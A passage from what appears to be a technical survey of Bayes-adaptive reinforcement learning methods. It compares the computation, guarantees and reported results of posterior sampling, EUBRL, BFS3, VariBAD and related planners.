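Posterior sampling, which appeared in the chain results as Bayesian DP, takes much less computation than searching over beliefs. The agent draws one θ from its belief and acts as if it were true until it draws another. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933, and Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000. The agent explores because samples from an uncertain belief vary, and some make a neglected action look good.

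However, the agent doesn't consider what it could learn from an action or how long it could use the information. In the two-step problem with a flat prior and a safe reward of 0.55, the sampled θ is above 0.55 with probability 0.45, so the agent takes the risky action first 45% of the time. It would do the same if the problem had only one step, when information has no use. If it draws a new θ for each step, its expected total is about 1.074, compared with 1.10 for always playing safe and 1.108 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

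Posterior sampling can also waste time in longer problems. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The agent gets several episodes of 15 steps and returns to the start after each one. A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent using posterior sampling picks one possible cell, walks straight there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already checked. It needs six episodes to do as well as the agent that knew the goal.

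The method remains popular because it only requires solving ordinary MDPs. It is also useful when an agent can't explore at all. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws models from a weighted collection to generate training data for a policy that has to learn from a fixed dataset.

### Rewarding uncertainty

Another approach that needs little computation is to solve the mean model, as under certainty equivalence, but add a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The best-known Bayesian version is BEB, which Kolter and Ng proposed in 2009. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, write the bonus as a constant β divided by one plus the total count for that state and action, including the prior counts.

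In the two-step problem, the flat prior has a total count of 2, so the risky action gets a bonus of β/3. The safe action gets none if the agent already knows its result. The agent explores if 0.5 + β/3 exceeds 0.55, that is, if β exceeds 0.15. But with only one step left, the same β makes it choose the risky action, which lowers its expected reward by 0.05. No fixed β leads to the right choice at this belief in both cases. Guez and colleagues had to use a different β for each benchmark to get the best results from BEB, which did not benefit from extra planning time.

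Ma and Lee's own method, EUBRL, mixes the estimated reward with a measure of uncertainty instead of adding the two. If E is the agent's uncertainty about a state and action, and u is E divided by its largest possible value, the planner uses the reward

(1 − u) · estimated reward + u · E

With E = 1/√n after n visits, u is 0.5 after four visits and 0.1 after 100. At first, the agent mostly ignores its unreliable reward estimates and goes where it is uncertain. Later it relies on the estimates. It updates its belief from the data and then solves a single MDP with value iteration.

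On the full chain, EUBRL averaged 3,473, slightly above BEB's 3,430 and well above both certainty equivalence and posterior sampling. A 2010 method with a variance-based bonus scored 3,465, a difference within the margin of error, although Ma and Lee present EUBRL's result as better than those of all earlier methods. EUBRL's advantage was clearer on larger problems in which the agent must make many correct moves before it finds a reward. In a version with random transitions and several competing rewards, one variant of EUBRL succeeded in every run, while posterior sampling became less reliable as the problem grew.

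They also prove that EUBRL is within ε of the optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this number is

|S||A| / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + |S|²|A| / (ε(1 − γ)²)

For a five-state problem with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the formula gives 100,000 steps, while the chain test lasts only 1,000. The comparison is with an agent that knows θ, not with the Bayes-optimal policy. The theorem also requires a suitable prior. Ma and Lee construct a bandit in which the prior is concentrated on wrong parameter values, so the uncertainty is low from the start and the agent is likely to keep choosing the worse arm indefinitely.

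### Near-Bayes-optimal on most steps

Asmuth and Littman (2012) developed BFS3 from sparse sampling in *Learning is planning*. Its guarantee is stated in terms of the Bayes-optimal policy itself. The planner uses upper and lower bounds to choose which paths to simulate, much as HSVI does. For each simulated transition, it draws a model from the belief at the current node, then discards that model.

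The theorem for BFS3 has two conditions. The underlying search must plan well when given the true MDP, and the agent's predictions for a state and action must become accurate after N observations. If both hold, then with high probability BFS3 acts approximately Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

A polynomial-time bound for a point-based planner limits the algorithm's running time but doesn't guarantee anything about its policy. The BFS3 theorem does give a guarantee about the policy, but it counts the agent's steps in the environment and assumes that the computation before each step succeeds. Each decision requires at most t·d·|A|²·C² simulated transitions, where t is the number of simulated paths and d is their length. With four actions, C = 5, and 1,000 paths of 50 steps each, that is 20 million transitions. But in the worst case t has to be |A|ᵈ, or about 10³⁰ paths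 in this example. Asmuth and Littman call their assumption that far fewer are enough "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable".

The steps that the theorem exempts may be the ones that matter most, because an agent usually knows least at the start, when rewards have the most weight. At γ = 0.95, the first 100 steps account for 99.4% of the total weight in the discounted return. If those steps are among the exempted ones, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the agent's return from the start. It is more useful when the agent acts for a long time and later rewards still count.

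BFS3 can benefit from a problem's structure because it only needs to draw models from the belief. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that it has handled problems with up to 10¹⁶ states when the prior used techniques such as parameter tying.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Once the agent knows θ, it can follow the solution of an ordinary MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, use this fact to measure how hard a BAMDP is. They assume a finite list of candidate models that contains the true one. A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain of the model, whatever results it has seen. The problem's information horizon, I, is the largest information horizon of any policy. For example, if the first action always reveals the model, I = 2.

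A planner then needs to consider beliefs only for the first I steps. For the remaining H − I steps of a problem with H steps, it can solve each candidate MDP separately. If X is the number of hyperstates and there are m candidate models, the cost falls from the order of m|S||A|XH to

m|S||A| · (X·I + |S|(H − I))

With 100 physical states, 100,000 hyperstates, H = 1,000 and I = 10, this reduces the work by a factor of about 91.

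Few problems meet the definition, because it requires complete certainty under every policy. In the two-model example, the information horizon is infinite because no number of wins or losses completely rules out either model, and because an agent that always plays safe learns nothing.

To relax this requirement, Arumugam and Singh round beliefs. They choose a finite set of beliefs, including those that assign probability 1 to one model, so that every possible belief is within total variation distance δ of a member of the set. With two models, this distance is |p − p′|. The planner replaces each belief with a nearby one from the set. An agent that is almost certain may then count as completely certain, which can shorten the information horizon. Rounding doesn't help with the policy that always plays safe, because that agent's belief stays at p = 0.5.

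If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rounded problem's value at step h differs from the true one by at most 2δ(H − h)(H − h + 1), and a policy based on it loses at most

4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)²

For H = 10 and h = 1, the loss is at most 3,600δ. Guaranteeing a loss below 1, out of a maximum total reward of 10, requires δ below 1/3,600. This takes about 1,800 beliefs for two candidate models but more than two trillion for five. The bound is no more practical than those for point-based planners, which also depend on how closely a finite sample covers the beliefs. Arumugam and Singh present their results as theory and do not test the method on any problem.

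### Learning to summarize the history

Rounding a belief still requires computing it exactly first. VariBAD instead trains neural networks to summarise past experience and to choose actions using that summary. The designer supplies a collection of training environments, which serves as the prior, and the agent trains on many of them.

One network, the encoder, reads the history of states, actions and rewards one step at a time. Its output is the mean and standard deviation of a short list of numbers, m, that describes the current environment. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the states and rewards of the entire run from m, including the part the agent has not seen yet. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps to predict the environment. At step t, training maximizes

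average of log p(run | m) − KL( qₜ(m) ‖ qₜ₋₁(m) )

where qₜ is the encoder's current distribution for m and KL measures how far it is from the previous one. The first term rewards good predictions, and the second discourages the encoder from changing its belief without a reason.

A third network chooses actions from the physical state and the encoder's output, and is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the return over the whole run. It learns to explore because identifying the environment early increases the return in later episodes. After training, the agent chooses each action with one pass through the encoder and the policy network, without using the decoder or planning.

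On the grid with a hidden goal, from the third episode on, VariBAD did as well as an agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier, and posterior sampling reached it three episodes later. Zintgraf and colleagues also report that VariBAD collected more reward while learning than existing methods did on simulated robots. These problems have continuous states and actions, and nobody can write down a convenient prior over their transition probabilities.

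VariBAD in a sense returns to precomputed policies. Like BEETLE, it computes a policy for every belief in advance and only looks up an action at run time. It stores the policy in a network instead of a list of α-functions, and it samples beliefs by following the policy as it improves instead of following a random one. It has no bound on the loss, and its summary may be meaningless in an environment unlike those used in training.

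*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces the wider family of agents that adapt through memory, from RL² in 2016 to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. RL² also trains a network on many environments, but it has no decoder, so its training doesn't require its memory to represent a belief.

### Adding search to learned beliefs

A learned policy can also guide an online search. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned belief with sequential Monte Carlo planning. It simulates K possible futures, called particles, in parallel. After each simulated step, it gives more weight to particles with higher rewards and higher predicted values, then copies the heavily weighted ones and drops others. The first actions of the surviving particles indicate what the agent should do, and the policy network learns to imitate them. These better training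 targets are meant to reduce the number of computationally intensive network updates.

The researchers tested the method on two small problems, with 30 training runs for each setting. On a grid with uncertain rewards, performance clearly improved when they increased planning from eight particles and one step of lookahead to 32 particles and four steps. In a search for the maximum of an unknown function, increasing the number of particles from eight to 32 slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the noise from using few particles may have encouraged useful exploration.

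The results don't establish De Vries and colleagues' claim that their method is more efficient than earlier ones. They compared it only with a version of RL² that failed to learn on either problem, which they acknowledge may be due to poor tuning. Their own agents also stopped improving early and then got slightly worse. The grid results do support the narrower claim that search can improve a learned policy.

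### Goals that depend on what has happened

Some goals are hard to express as a reward for each transition. A robot may have to visit three rooms in order, or move between two places forever while avoiding a third. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such goals, and a standard conversion turns each formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records progress so far. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) add the automaton's state q to the hyperstate, which becomes (s,b,q), and search over these hyperstates with a modified BAMCP.

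Unlike the original, their planner updates the belief at every simulated step. The updated belief only labels the node. Transitions still come from the model drawn at the root, so the argument about simulated histories is unaffected. The planner also ends a simulation as soon as the automaton shows that the goal has become impossible. It adds small rewards for partial progress because a reward given only at the end would be hard to find.

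In continuous problems, each neural network in a set predicts the next state, and the belief assigns each network a probability. The networks form a finite list of candidate models, as before, but they come from training on data instead of from a prior.

The table gives results for a slippery ten-by-ten grid. The rival learns action values directly from experience, without a model of the environment.

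| Goal | Measure | Bayesian planner | Rival without a model | Training episodes, planner and rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one target | Success rate | 99.33% | 98.11% | 200 and 200 |
| Reach two targets in order, avoid a third area | Success rate | 99.41% | 96.78% | 75 and 125 |
| Reach three targets in order | Success rate | 99.81% | 99.50% | 75 and 125 |
| Keep returning to two targets | Completed cycles | 4.54 | 3.94 | 300 and 400 |

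The final success rates are close, so the planner's main gain is needing fewer episodes for three of the four goals. It used more computation per step, which the comparison does not include.

Ordinary BAMCP reached the three targets in order in only 7.84% of runs after the same number of episodes. Its search tree did not include the automaton's state, so the planner could not track which targets it had already reached. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that BAMCP plans badly under uncertainty. Removing the rewards for partial progress reduced success about as much, to 5.67% after 75 episodes.

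A model also lets the agent check an action before taking it. Hau and Abate tried a version that switches to the second-best action if the best one is too likely to lead straight into a forbidden area. Over 40 training episodes, the number of violations fell from 21.5 to 18.7.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ mainly in when they compute and in what they promise.

| Method | Work before acting | Work per decision | Guarantee | Problems handled |
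|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEETLE | Minutes to hours | Under 0.3 s in tests | None after projection | Good results with up to 8 unknown parameters |
| Point-based planning on a finite list of models | Up to hours | Compare stored α-vectors | Loss shrinks with more models if the planner solves the resulting POMDP well | 900 states in the traffic test |
| BAMCP | None | 0.25 to 1.5 s in the main tests | Bayes-optimal in the limit of unlimited simulations | Infinite grid with a structured prior |
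| BFS3 | None | Up to t·d·\|A\|²·C² simulated transitions | Near-Bayes-optimal on all but polynomially many steps, if the search works | 10¹⁶ states with a structured prior |
| Posterior sampling | None | Solve one MDP per draw | Not Bayes-optimal | Any MDP the agent can solve |
| EUBRL | None | Solve one MDP per policy update | Near the true optimum on all but a bounded number of steps | Chains and grids |
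| VariBAD | Train on many environments | One pass through two networks | None | Simulated robots |

At 1.5 seconds per step, BAMCP can take more than eight hours for a single run of 20,000 steps in the maze. Precomputing or learning a policy can take less computation overall than planning online if many devices share the policy. Online planning is better suited to an agent that makes few decisions or whose prior changes often.

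There is little direct evidence on which approach earns more reward. Neither Guez and colleagues nor de Vries and colleagues compared their methods with a point-based planner. Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with posterior sampling and hand-coded optimal strategies on the grid with the hidden goal. Hau and Abate write that an earlier point-based method for temporal-logic goals scales poorly, but they did not run it.

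The chain is the only problem on which many of the scores can be compared. Ma and Lee list BEETLE far below every other method in their table, but they give its 2006 score without a standard error, so they probably copied it rather than rerunning the planner. The closest thing to a controlled test is in Hoang's thesis. There, BPVI, which replans at every step, did far better than the precomputed Interactive Bayesian RL policy on the full chain but worse on the version with one unknown parameter. No published comparison covered here tests BAMCP or VariBAD against a point-based planner with the same prior, problem and total computing time.
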